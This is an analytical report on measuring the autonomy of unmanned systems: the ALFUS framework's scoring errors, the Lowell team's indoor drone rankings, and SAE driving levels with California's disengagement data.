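To score a system, an assessor first chooses the metrics that apply and gives each a weight. She divides the mission into tasks and subtasks, scores the lowest-level ones on each metric, and averages the results up through the levels until the whole mission has a score on each axis. If the system has been designed but not built, she can score the first layer of tasks directly. This early score might well differ from a later bottom-up score because it leaves out lower-level details.

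Huang and colleagues were turning this procedure into a spreadsheet by 2005. The example in the 2007 volume is a mission to scout a route. One of its main tasks is to follow tactically, and one of the subtasks within that is to move to a standoff position. This subtask scores 6 on one mission metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The printed calculation is:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

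The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not a weighted average, because the formula divides by the number of metrics. A weighted average divides by the sum of the weights:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / (1 + 1.2) = 15.6 / 2.2 ≈ 7.1

The printed rule multiplies the correct weighted average by the mean weight, in this case 1.1. Two perfect scores of 10 would give (10 × 1 + 10 × 1.2) / 2 = 11, on a scale that ends at 10. The error also compounds at each layer of the task tree. If the mean weight were 1.1 at each of three layers, a perfect system would score about 13.3.

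The error would not change the ranking of two vehicles with the same tasks and weights, because both scores would rise by the same factor. It matters when a buyer compares missions with different weights or looks up the score in the reference table, where 7.8 rounds to level 8 and 7.1 to level 7.

The weight of 1.2 also breaks the framework's interim rule. Until the group agreed on guidelines, assessors were to give each metric a weight of 1, or 0 if it was irrelevant. The printed formula can give the wrong score even with these weights. If the second metric in the example were irrelevant, the formula would give (6 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 2 = 3, although the only relevant score is 6. To get 6, the assessor also has to leave the irrelevant metric out of the count.

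Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total such as 1. If they did, the assessor could simply add up the weighted scores, and neither problem would arise.

### When an average hides a weakness

Averaging can be the wrong way to combine scores, even with correct weights. Huang and colleagues describe a vehicle with poor perception and advanced tactical behaviour. If it scores 3 for perception and 9 for tactics, its average is 6, but it cannot use its tactics on things it fails to perceive. They recommend using the lower score in such cases.

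Huang's slides compare three ways to combine the mission metrics. The *serial* method adds all the scores and rescales the total to run from 0 to 10, and the *parallel* method takes the lowest score. The *hybrid* method sorts the metrics into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, combines the scores within each category and takes the lowest of the four results. Suppose a vehicle has two scores in each category:

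| Category | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 8, 6 | 7 |
| Orient | 7, 7 | 7 |
| Decide | 9, 9 | 9 |
| Act | 3, 7 | 5 |

The serial method gives 7, the parallel method 3 and the hybrid 5. The slides point out that a level 7 from the serial method might hide a very slow response that the user would never have accepted. The parallel method prevents this, but a buyer who demands level 7 from it has to pay for at least a 7 on every metric, including those that hardly affect the mission. The hybrid is a reasonable compromise if a strength can make up for a weakness within a category but not between categories. That depends on the metrics. Sharp cameras may compensate for a weak radar, but accurate steering does not compensate for brakes that respond too late.

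Adding up the scores on the three axes creates the same difficulty. The group's three designs with a sum of 15 (5, 5, 5; 2, 5, 8; and 7, 2, 6) are among 91 different profiles with that sum if each axis has whole-number scores from 0 to 10.

Suppose a mission requires 5 for its own complexity, 4 for the environment and 6 for human independence, which also adds up to 15. All three designs meet the total, but the first falls short by 1 on independence, the second by 3 on the mission and the third by 2 on the environment. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what a system can do, and that the gap can be on any axis, which is a good reason to compare requirements and capabilities one axis at a time.

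An appendix to the 2007 volume nevertheless tries out a version of the sum. Each axis is scored from 0 to 3, and the total gives a level from 0 to 9, with level 10 reserved as an ultimate goal. The 64 possible profiles are thus reduced to ten levels. Level 6, for example, covers both a system that scores 2 on every axis and one that scores 3 for mission, 3 for environment and 0 for independence. The second system is a remote-controlled vehicle on a very hard mission, so most of the skill belongs to its operator. The method assumes that every step on every axis is worth the same, which the appendix presents as a hypothesis. The group still thought a single number too simple, and it is greyed out in the diagram of the framework.

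### Axes that overlap

The three axes are also less separate than they appear in the diagrams. A rescue robot's environment may be a rubble pile and its mission to search that pile, so an assessor who scores the rubble on both axes counts one difficulty twice. Huang and colleagues imagined a spectrum that runs from irrelevant surroundings, such as an ocean thousands of miles away, through the space in which the robot operates and the objects in it, to the mission itself. They had no rule for where on it the environment ends and the mission begins. The group considered merging the two axes but kept them apart because it thought three axes described autonomy better.

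Members also disagreed about whether help from a person changes a mission's complexity. Some argued that it does, because people and machines divide work differently. Others held that a mission has the same requirements whoever performs it. The second view suits a buyer better, because she can set the requirements before she knows how much help each vehicle will need.

The framework measures planning on two axes. The mission axis includes the percentage of the mission that the system can perform without a prior plan, and the human-independence axis includes the portion of the plan that a person prepared. A vehicle that gets better at planning for itself is likely to score higher on both, so anyone who adds the scores together unintentionally gives planning extra weight.

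The mission metrics also mix the difficulty of the job with the ability of the system. Some describe the work, such as the number of subtasks, while others describe what the system can do, such as how well it copes with changes to the mission. A high mission score could therefore mean that the system was given a hard mission or that it can handle one. Unless the score also reflects success, a vehicle that attempts a difficult mission and fails could still get a high score for complexity. The authors expected people to write the required accuracy and safety margins into the mission's goals, and also discussed a possible fourth axis for the system's performance.

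### What the group left undefined

Much of the framework was still unfinished in 2007, after 17 workshops. Several environmental metrics were marked "to be defined" and had no scale. The group also had no agreed procedure for calculating how much a small change in the inputs would alter the result. If one assessor gives a subtask a 5 and another gives it a 7, a buyer cannot tell whether a one-level difference between two vehicles is real.

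The procedure scores one mission, but a buyer usually wants to know about a vehicle. Huang and colleagues considered averaging a vehicle's levels over all of its missions, but noted that this might mean breaking down every mission in every environment where the vehicle had to work, which would take enormous effort. They had also stopped concentrating on the spreadsheet until the members could agree on the metrics.

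Even the number of levels was optional. A programme could start with five reference points, ranging from remote control to full autonomy, and add more between them. At the middle point, the person and the machine do roughly equal work. The two examples given have 8 and 11 levels. This flexibility made it easier for agencies to agree, but it weakened the common language they wanted, because "level 6" could mean different things in different programmes.

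### Adoption up to 2026

The framework's terms spread further than its scoring method. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2008) lists three ASTM International standards that adopted the terms or referred to them extensively, covering search-and-rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and undersea vehicles. The Army's Future Combat Systems programme worked with the group from 2004, and its lead contractor drew up five levels of its own that were consistent with the framework.

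In January 2008 the group moved to SAE International, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, and became a subcommittee on performance measures. SAE published a 13-page document of terms in 2013 and reaffirmed it in 2019. The current edition, SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025), has the status "Stabilized", a label that SAE International (2011) uses for a document frozen at its last active revision. The document defines terms but does not standardize the scoring procedure.

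Support at the Pentagon also weakened. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised dropping autonomy levels, which applied to efforts like ALFUS. Bornstein, who repeated the board's alternative to industry in 2015, had earlier helped sponsor the Army Research Laboratory's funding for ALFUS. This suggests that priorities were changing, but does not prove that every military programme gave up the framework. Outside the Pentagon, Newman named ALFUS as an example of the scales he considers unsound.

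Army engineers looked for something easier to use. In *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level of Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011) proposed testing a vehicle's components without reference to any mission or environment, the opposite of the NIST group's approach. In *A framework for predicting the mission-specific performance of autonomous unmanned systems*, Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014) wrote that the field had not validated and adopted any single measure of autonomy. They wanted to predict how well a system would perform at a given level of autonomy, instead of scoring one run of one scenario afterward.

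The three axes have lasted better than the arithmetic. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a text for robotics students, describes ALFUS as a model for combining tests rather than a test, and says its drawbacks prevent direct implementation. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, on autonomous vehicles, still calls ALFUS "general but useful". Researchers who wanted to use the axes had to supply their own tests and scales, as one group did for small indoor drones.

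## Seven small drones scored and ranked for indoor missions

The US Army wanted small drones that could search tunnels and buildings, and it paid a team at the University of Massachusetts Lowell to measure how well existing models could do this. Between 2021 and 2023 the team published two autonomy rankings of the same seven drones. One was based on each drone's parts and software, and the other on its results in indoor flight tests. The Skydio X2D came first in the ranking based on parts and software and last in the one based on flight tests.

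The rankings come from a larger project that also covered radio range, noise, mapping and much else. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 230 tests on eight drones, one of which does not appear in either autonomy ranking. The Army's most important requirement was flight without GPS, followed by avoiding collisions, perching to keep watch, working in poor light and fitting through a door. Only two of the seven ranked drones, the Cleo Robotics Dronut and the Flyability Elios 2, are designed for indoor use. The other five, the Lumenier Nighthawk V3, Parrot ANAFI, Skydio X2D, Teal Golden Eagle and Vantage Robotics Vesper, are outdoor reconnaissance drones.

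### A level and a list of parts

The ranking by parts uses a measure called *non-contextual autonomous potential*, or NCAP. Durst and colleagues proposed it for ground vehicles in 2011 because the existing measures needed extensive testing on real missions. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) extended it to unmanned systems in general.

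The measure starts with a level from 0 to 3. It divides a machine's work into perception (sensing), modelling (building a map or recognising objects), planning and execution. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Hertel, Donald and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each level. A drone at level 0 may carry several cameras, but a person does all the flying. At level 1 it detects objects in the video, but a person still steers. At level 2 it suggests paths for a person to choose from, and at level 3 it carries out its own plan without help.

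A high level does not mean that the machine does its work well. As RoboticLab explains, a system that fails its mission completely, but does so autonomously, keeps the same level. NCAP therefore adds a second number for the quality of the components. The Lowell team calculated it from ten features, four of which appear here beside the levels:

| Drone | Level | Flight time (min) | Weight (g) | Sensors | Smart behaviours |
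|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dronut | 3 | 15 | 370 | 3 | 2 |
| Elios 2 | 1 | 10 | 1,450 | 10 | 7 |
| Nighthawk V3 | 0 | 22 | 1,200 | 4 | 5 |
| Parrot ANAFI | 3 | 32 | 500 | 10 | 5 |
| Skydio X2D | 3 | 23 | 775 | 11 | 10 |
| Golden Eagle | 0 | 30 | 1,044 | 7 | 3 |
| Vesper | 0 | 50 | 697 | 6 | 2 |

The other six features are charging time, video resolution, field of view, maximum range, thermal camera resolution and top speed.

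The levels correspond poorly to the smart behaviours in the last column. The team's *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines these as preprogrammed autonomous behaviours, such as automatic landing, obstacle avoidance and flying to a waypoint. The Nighthawk has five of them but gets level 0 because the team found no modelling, planning or execution in it. The Dronut has two and gets level 3. Under the definition Hertel and colleagues use, a level 3 drone needs no human input during its mission. The Dronut's ability to avoid obstacles and land by itself is weak evidence of that.

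### Four sums and a product

The usual way to combine the ten features is to normalise (rescale) each one and take a weighted sum:

S = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w₁₀n₁₀

Here n is a normalised feature, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Hertel and colleagues tried four ways to normalise. The table shows each one applied to the longest flight time (the Vesper's 50 minutes) and the shortest (the Elios 2's 10 minutes).

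| Method | Formula | Vesper | Elios 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the maximum | x / max | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Divide by the sum | x / sum | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Map the range | (x − min) / (max − min) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | 1.98 | −1.32 |

Mapping the range onto 0 to 1 gives the worst drone zero, even if it is only slightly worse than the rest. It also loses proportions, so scores of 1.00 and 0.00 don't show that one drone flies five times as long as the other. Dividing by the maximum or the sum keeps that ratio. A z-score is the number of standard deviations from the average, so one extreme drone can shift every other drone's score.

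The alternative is a weighted product, which uses the raw features x:

P = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀

With a weight of 0.1, doubling the flight time multiplies the score by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Measuring flight time in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every drone's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and the features don't need to be normalised. Features for which less is better, such as mass and charging time, get negative exponents.

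The team calculated all five scores twice, first with a weight of 0.1 for every feature and then with weights that reflected its own preferences: 0.30 for smart behaviours, 0.15 for sensors, 0.10 for each of the three camera features and between 0.03 and 0.07 for each of the rest. In the table below, "7 → 4" means seventh with equal weights and fourth with the preferred ones.

| Drone | Maximum | Sum | Range | z-score | Product |
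|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2D | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Golden Eagle | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 2 → 3 |
| Vesper | 3 → 5 | 2 → 5 | 3 → 5 | 6 → 2 | 3 → 6 |
| Parrot ANAFI | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| Nighthawk V3 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 5 |
| Dronut | 6 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 5 → 7 | 7 → 7 | 6 → 7 |
| Elios 2 | 7 → 4 | 6 → 3 | 7 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 7 → 4 |

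The Skydio is first in all ten rankings, while every other drone changes position at least once. In the product ranking, the Elios 2 rises from seventh to fourth under the preferred weights, and the Vesper falls from third to sixth. The Elios 2 rises because it has more smart behaviours than any drone except the Skydio, and the preferred weights increase the share of behaviours and sensors from 20% to 45%. The Vesper falls because its strengths, flight time and range, count for less.

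### Errors in the z-scores

The largest differences between the columns come from errors in the z-scores, though Hertel and colleagues treat the differences as a reason to prefer the product. Each z-score is a distance from the average, so the weighted sums for all seven drones must add up to zero. The published sums add up to −0.09 with equal weights and 0.15 with the preferred weights, which is too far from zero to be explained by rounding.

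Recalculating the z-scores from the features gives the published numbers for five drones and the opposite signs for the other two. With equal weights, the Elios 2 should have −0.22 instead of 0.22, and the Vesper 0.27 instead of −0.27. The same two signs are wrong with the preferred weights. The numbers also match only if slower charging and heavier bodies raise a drone's score, the reverse of what the team intended.

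With these errors corrected, the Elios 2 falls from second place to last on equal-weight z-scores. The z-scores then give the same order as mapping the range when the weights are equal, and the same order as dividing by the maximum when the weights follow the team's preferences. For a given set of weights, no drone's rank differs by more than two places between any two of the five methods. Changing the weights moves two drones by three places on the product method alone. For these drones, the choice of weights matters more to a buyer than the choice of normalisation, and the product method does not help with choosing the weights.

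### What goes into the product

The product also depends on how the team filled gaps in the data. Norton and colleagues instruct testers to give any unknown feature its worst value. The Vesper's charging time was unknown, and its published score of 3.56 corresponds to 120 minutes, the slowest in the group. If its battery charges in an hour, the Vesper scores about 3.81 and passes the Golden Eagle to take second place.

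Camera resolutions cause a different problem because the team replaced them with ranks, starting at 1 for the lowest. The product then treats rank 4 as twice rank 2, although ranks only show order. The order may also be wrong. The data report lists the Vesper's thermal camera at 320 × 240 pixels and the Parrot's at 320 × 256, but the published scores fit a rank of 3 for the Vesper and 2 for the Parrot. The 2021 feature table lists the Vesper's camera as "320p", which may explain the discrepancy. Ranking the cameras by pixels would put the Parrot third and the Vesper fourth.

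The last step combines the components with the level. The original NCAP simply added the two numbers. Hertel and colleagues objected that a class from 0 to 3 and a component score are very different quantities, and plotted them on separate axes instead. They then measured each drone's distance from the corner of the graph, which merges the two numbers again:

autonomy distance = √(level² + component score²)

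With equal weights and the product, the Dronut's distance is √(3² + 2.48²) ≈ 3.89. The Golden Eagle has level 0, so its distance is just its component score of 3.81, slightly behind the Dronut. If the team had weighed the drones in kilograms instead of grams, every component score would have roughly doubled, and the Golden Eagle would have won with a distance of 7.60 to the Dronut's 5.79. A different unit never changes the order of the products, but it affects how much the level counts in the distance.

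The preferred weights can also reverse the order of two drones at this step. In the handbook's comparison of the Dronut with the Elios 2, which is at level 1, the Dronut has the greater distance with equal weights, but the Elios 2 has the greater distance with the preferred weights. Norton and colleagues present this as a sign that the method adapts to what users need, and they advise equal weights for anyone without preferences. But equal weights are also a judgment, since they make charging time as important as the number of things a drone can do by itself.

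### Does flight time measure autonomy?

Eight of the ten features describe the battery, cameras, radio or airframe. With equal weights, they make up 80% of the component score. A better battery could therefore raise a drone's score without any change to the software that flies it.

One argument for counting flight time is that a person has to change the battery. An hour of flying takes at least six batteries with the Elios 2 and two with the Vesper. Flight time therefore indirectly measures how often the drone needs a person, which a count of battery changes would measure directly.

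Weight is harder to defend. A light drone may be easier to carry into a building, but that is only a convenience. Protective hardware adds weight, so a drone can lose points for carrying the cage that lets it survive a collision without help. Maximum range is even harder to defend. The handbook defines it as the greatest distance at which a drone can keep communicating and operating. A longer radio link most helps a drone that needs its operator, so the feature partly measures how well a drone can be remote-controlled.

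Sensors and smart behaviours are more closely related to autonomy. If only these two counted, with equal weights, the Elios 2 would be second on the product and the Dronut, despite its level of 3, would be last. But the number of sensors indicates little about what the software does with their data, as Atyabi and colleagues pointed out about the Draper Laboratory's measure. The number of behaviours depends on whether a manufacturer lists "take off" and "land" as one function or two.

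The handbook describes a way to account for such differences, in which a tester decides how many steps, n, separate a feature from pure autonomy, gives it a weight of 2^−n and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A feature one step away would count half as much as autonomy itself, and a feature three steps away an eighth as much. This is better than equal weights, but people who disagree about whether battery life is two steps away or four will still get different rankings.

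The component score still has some use, because an Army buyer needs to know how far a drone can fly and how much it weighs. But these are mostly requirements that a drone either meets or fails, and the buyer could check them on a specification sheet before asking how autonomous the drone is.

### A score from test flights

For the other ranking, the team tested the drones indoors on flying through corridors, doorways and windows, taking off, landing, flying figures of eight until the battery ran down, and inspecting a room. *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments* (Donald, Gavriel and colleagues, 2023) bases its scores on the three axes of the NIST framework.

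The team recorded features such as the light level, the width of the opening and the number of crashes, and used *fuzzy rules* to combine them. A fuzzy rule can apply to some degree, rather than only fully or not at all. In one example from the handbook, the result is very good if the number of crashes and the light level are both low.

Suppose a drone crashes once in a corridor with a light level of 135 lux. On the team's scales, no crashes are fully "low" and 1.25 or more are not low at all, so one crash is low to a degree of 0.2. The light is low to a degree of 0.6. One common way to handle "and" is to take the smaller number, so the rule applies with a strength of 0.2. It pulls the score toward 1, the value for "very good". Other rules pull toward other values, and the score is their average, weighted by strength:

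score = (strength₁ × value₁ + strength₂ × value₂ + …) / (strength₁ + strength₂ + …)

If the only other rule that applies has a strength of 0.5 and a value of 0.5 ("medium"), the score is (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 0.64.

This avoids the sharp boundaries of the NIST reference table and lets pilots adjust the rules in ordinary words. But a score now depends on dozens of judgments about where "low" ends and what counts as "good", and the team did not report how much changing those judgments would change the rankings.

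One set of rules scores the environment and another scores the mission. A final set combines them, so that two high scores give "very good" and two low scores give "very bad". For take-off and landing, the mission score depends on crashes, rollovers and the share of attempts that succeeded. These measure results, so a high "mission complexity" score here means that the drone did well, however difficult the mission was.

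The human-independence axis contributes nothing because Donald and colleagues had no data for it and set it to the lowest level, full remote control, for every drone in every test. According to the handbook, people did fly the take-off and landing tests entirely by remote control, so a drone's score for those tests measures how well it flies with a person at the controls. The Skydio's path planning could not directly raise its score, and the Nighthawk lost no points for having no planning.

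This probably explains part of the reversal between the two rankings. A drone's automatic safety checks could even lower its score, since Donald and colleagues note that these checks can affect its ability to take off or land near obstacles. The team's scores don't show how often that happened.

### The effect of missing tests

The scores from the data report are:

| Drone | Combined | Corridors | Openings | Take-off | Landing | Room | Endurance |
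|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Eagle | 0.95 | – | – | 0.99 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Nighthawk V3 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Vesper | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 | – |
| Elios 2 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Dronut | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Parrot ANAFI | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Skydio X2D | 0.77 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

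The combined score is again a weighted product. Missing tests get a weight of zero and the others share the weight equally, which makes the result a *geometric mean*: multiply a drone's k scores together and take the kth root. For the Nighthawk, with four scores, that is

(0.84 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.87)^(1/4) ≈ 0.92

and for the Elios 2, with six,

(1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.50 × 0.76)^(1/6) ≈ 0.85.

The Nighthawk wins although the Elios 2 scored 1.0 on all four of the tests they share. The only scores that pull the Elios 2 down come from tests for which the Nighthawk has none. The same applies to all three drones ranked above it:

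| Comparison with the Elios 2 | Shared tests | Other drone | Elios 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Eagle | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Nighthawk V3 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Vesper | 5 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

None of the three has a score for endurance, where no drone scored above 0.76. If the Nighthawk had taken the two tests it missed and earned the average score on each, its combined score would have been about 0.84, slightly below the Elios 2's.

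Norton and colleagues were aware of the problem and required a "best in class" drone to have a combined score of at least 0.85 and results from at least three tests. The Nighthawk, the Vesper and the Elios 2 qualified, but the Golden Eagle did not because it had results from only two tests. A drone could still benefit from skipping a hard test under this rule.

The data report lists the Nighthawk's endurance flight and several of the Golden Eagle's flights, including those through doorways and hallways, as cancelled because of safety concerns. A drone that testers considered unsafe to fly indoors still got the highest combined score for indoor autonomy. The ranking by parts treats a missing feature as the worst value, while the combined score leaves out missing tests. The first rule is probably too harsh on a drone whose manufacturer published no charging time, but for a test cancelled because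 the drone was dangerous, a low score would be more reasonable than no score.

The Skydio's last place is also less certain than it looks, because it has no scores for corridors or openings in this ranking. Elsewhere in the same data report, it is among the best in class at getting through doorways and hallways. If it had scored 1.0 in both missing categories, its combined score would have been 0.84, enough for fifth place. Take-off and landing are the only tests with scores for all seven drones. The Elios 2 and the Parrot share first place in those tests, the Skydio is sixth, just behind the Vesper, and the Dronut is last.

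### Choosing for a particular mission

A combined score with equal weights suits a buyer whose missions involve every task equally. Donald and colleagues suggest splitting a planned mission into tasks, such as take-off, flying through corridors and clearing rooms, and weighting each by its importance.

For room clearing alone, the Vesper ranks first with 0.85. For a mission split equally between corridors, openings and room clearing, the Elios 2 leads with 0.91, followed by the Vesper with 0.88. For corridors and room clearing without openings, the Vesper overtakes the Elios 2 only when room clearing has about two-thirds of the weight. A buyer can therefore make a sensible choice between these two drones by knowing roughly how much of each task the mission involves.

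That assumes the score for each task measures what the buyer cares about. In the data report's separate comparison of room clearing, the Parrot and the Skydio are best in class in all four versions of the test, while the Vesper is not best in class in any. The autonomy score combines the detail a drone can see and the share of the room it covers with crashes, duration, light and obstructions. A soldier who needs to read a label on a barrel might prefer the Parrot, despite its score of 0.79.

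The main result of the endurance test is how long the drone can fly, but the autonomy score for that test uses only obstructions, crashes, light and speed. The Dronut gets the highest score, 0.76, and the Parrot shares the lowest, 0.50, yet the Parrot and the Skydio are best in class for flight duration. For a buyer who needs a drone for long searches, flight duration is a better guide than the autonomy score.

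The method of combining scores matters less here than the choice of tests, but it can still change the order of drones with close scores. With ordinary averages instead of geometric means, the Elios 2 gets 0.88 and the Vesper 0.87, which reverses their order. A very low score reduces the geometric mean more than the ordinary average, so the geometric mean suits missions in which failure at one task ruins the rest.

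Donald and colleagues call their combined score "predictive". Justifying that name would require flying complete missions and comparing the results with the predictions. Durst and colleagues made such a comparison in 2014, using a different formula, for an unmanned aircraft that tracked a target. Donald and colleagues planned to extend their method to whole-mission performance in future work.

### Outdoor tests without a ranking

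The project continued outdoors with the same eight drones. *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, January 2025) reports more than 100 tests for dense urban areas, most of the dated ones from 2023. The nine test methods include returning home, hovering in wind and flying through alleys, but none is an autonomy ranking. The later project publications that the University of Massachusetts Lowell lists cover radio links, trust and operators' attention, and include no new version of either ranking. The team does not explain the change. The new tests are closer to the approach NIST describes for standard robot tests, which isolate particular requirements and let others repeat the measurement.

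One of the new tests casts doubt on the old levels. The Vesper and the Golden Eagle, both at level 0, can return to their starting point automatically, while the Dronut, at level 3, cannot. The Vesper flew back from 700 metres in a minute and landed 1 metre from its starting point. The team had cited automatic return as evidence that the Parrot could execute plans. The Vesper may have gained this function in a software update after 2021, and Norton and colleagues warn that their results describe each drone only at the time of the test. Either way, a buyer who relied on the published levels in 2023 would have misjudged the Vesper and the Golden Eagle.

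The same test shows differences that an autonomy level would hide. The Skydio landed 2 metres from its starting point when it used GPS and 41 metres away when it navigated by camera. For a drone that has to work without GPS, the 41-metre error matters more.

The wind test comes closest to measuring operator independence, the quality that the indoor scores left out. A drone had to hover over a target for five seconds while facing the wind from each of four directions. It earned 25% for each direction if the operator's hands were off the controls and 12.5% if the operator had to keep correcting its position. In a wind of 20 miles per hour, the results were:

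| Drone | Hands off | Hands on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot ANAFI | 4 directions | 0 | 100% |
| Skydio X2D | 4 directions | 0 | 100% |
| Vesper | 1 direction | 3 | 62.5% |
| Golden Eagle | 0 | 4 directions | 50% |

The Golden Eagle needed its operator at the controls to hover even without artificial wind, so the test separates it from the other three drones, which its indoor autonomy score of 0.95 did not. The percentage still depends on the team's judgment that hands-on hovering is worth half as much as hands-off hovering. A drone that hovered by itself in two directions and failed in the other two would get the same 50% as the Golden Eagle, even though the Golden Eagle would keep its operator busy the whole time and the other drone would leave the operator free until the wind changed and it drifted off its target.

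## Robotaxis and how often they need human help

The Lowell team's wind test lasted only seconds, so it shows little about how much help a machine needs over months of ordinary work. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, have a much longer record. Waymo, the leading US operator, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). People in remote centres help such cars when they get stuck, so a company should be able to calculate from its logs how many miles its cars drive per request for help. Most public figures measure something else, including the levels that companies use to describe their cars.

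### Six levels for road vehicles

Robotaxis are usually called "level 4". The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard also known as J3016. It splits driving into parts and defines levels by whether a person or the system is responsible for each part.

The *dynamic driving task* covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to it and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions the makers designed the system for, such as certain streets, speeds, weather or times of day. The *fallback* is the response when something fails or the car is about to leave its ODD. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop.

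| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready to take over | Limited |
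| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3, she can stop watching but has to take over when the system alerts her. At level 4, she can fall asleep, because the car will stop safely if she doesn't respond. At level 5, the car can drive anywhere a typically skilled driver could, so it may still stop for a white-out snowstorm.

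The levels apply to features, not to whole cars. The same car can have a level 2 feature for highways, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature for parking.

Manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed a feature to do. SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level, and that a prototype designed for level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. The level stays the same even if the driver has to take the wheel every mile. Under the standard, the numbers name different divisions of work rather than ranks, so level 4 is not officially "better" than level 3. Most people still read them as ranks, including researchers who have modelled levels for AI agents on them.

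The 2021 edition is still current. A revision began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

### One district or a whole city

Suppose one company runs robotaxis in a single district, on dry days, on streets with a 25 mph speed limit. Another covers the whole city, including its freeways, in heavy rain and at night. Both are at level 4 because each system does all the driving and handles its own fallback within its ODD, even though the second company has solved a much harder problem.

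In a more extreme example from SAE International, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, yet a level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more advanced technology. SAE acknowledges that its standard combines two separate axes, the division of work and the conditions, into one set of levels. It therefore recommends stating the level and the ODD together, much as the NIST group wanted a score for the environment alongside the one for human independence.

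The roads a robotaxi may use can also change suddenly. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban closed a large part of the road network to the cars, but they remained at level 4. Companies may also restrict their own service areas for business reasons, so a map of where robotaxis operate is only a rough guide to what they can do.

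### Three kinds of human help

For its annual reports, California defined a *disengagement* as switching off the automated mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. In a driverless car, it means switching off the automated mode because the safety of the car, its occupants or the public requires it.

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot handle. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does all the driving.

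In *remote driving*, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. SAE International doesn't count this as driving automation at all.

A car is at level 3 if it relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, but it can stay at level 4 if that person only gives advice. The standard doesn't limit how often a car may need advice, so one level 4 fleet could need it every 10 miles and another every 10,000.

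### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies that tested automated cars to report every year how far they had driven and when their safety drivers took over. The companies compiled these figures themselves, and journalists soon used them to rank the companies. For 2018, Automotive Fleet reported that Waymo had the lowest rate of disengagements, at 0.09 per 1,000 miles, and Apple the highest.

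The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nearly half of those miles had no driver aboard. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the reports to criticise Nuro, a company that develops automated cars:

| Year | Nuro's test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
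|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's rate of disengagements roughly tripled. Its software may have gotten worse, or the company may have moved its tests to harder streets, tried out a new vehicle or told its drivers to be more careful. The totals don't show which of these happened. The California DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

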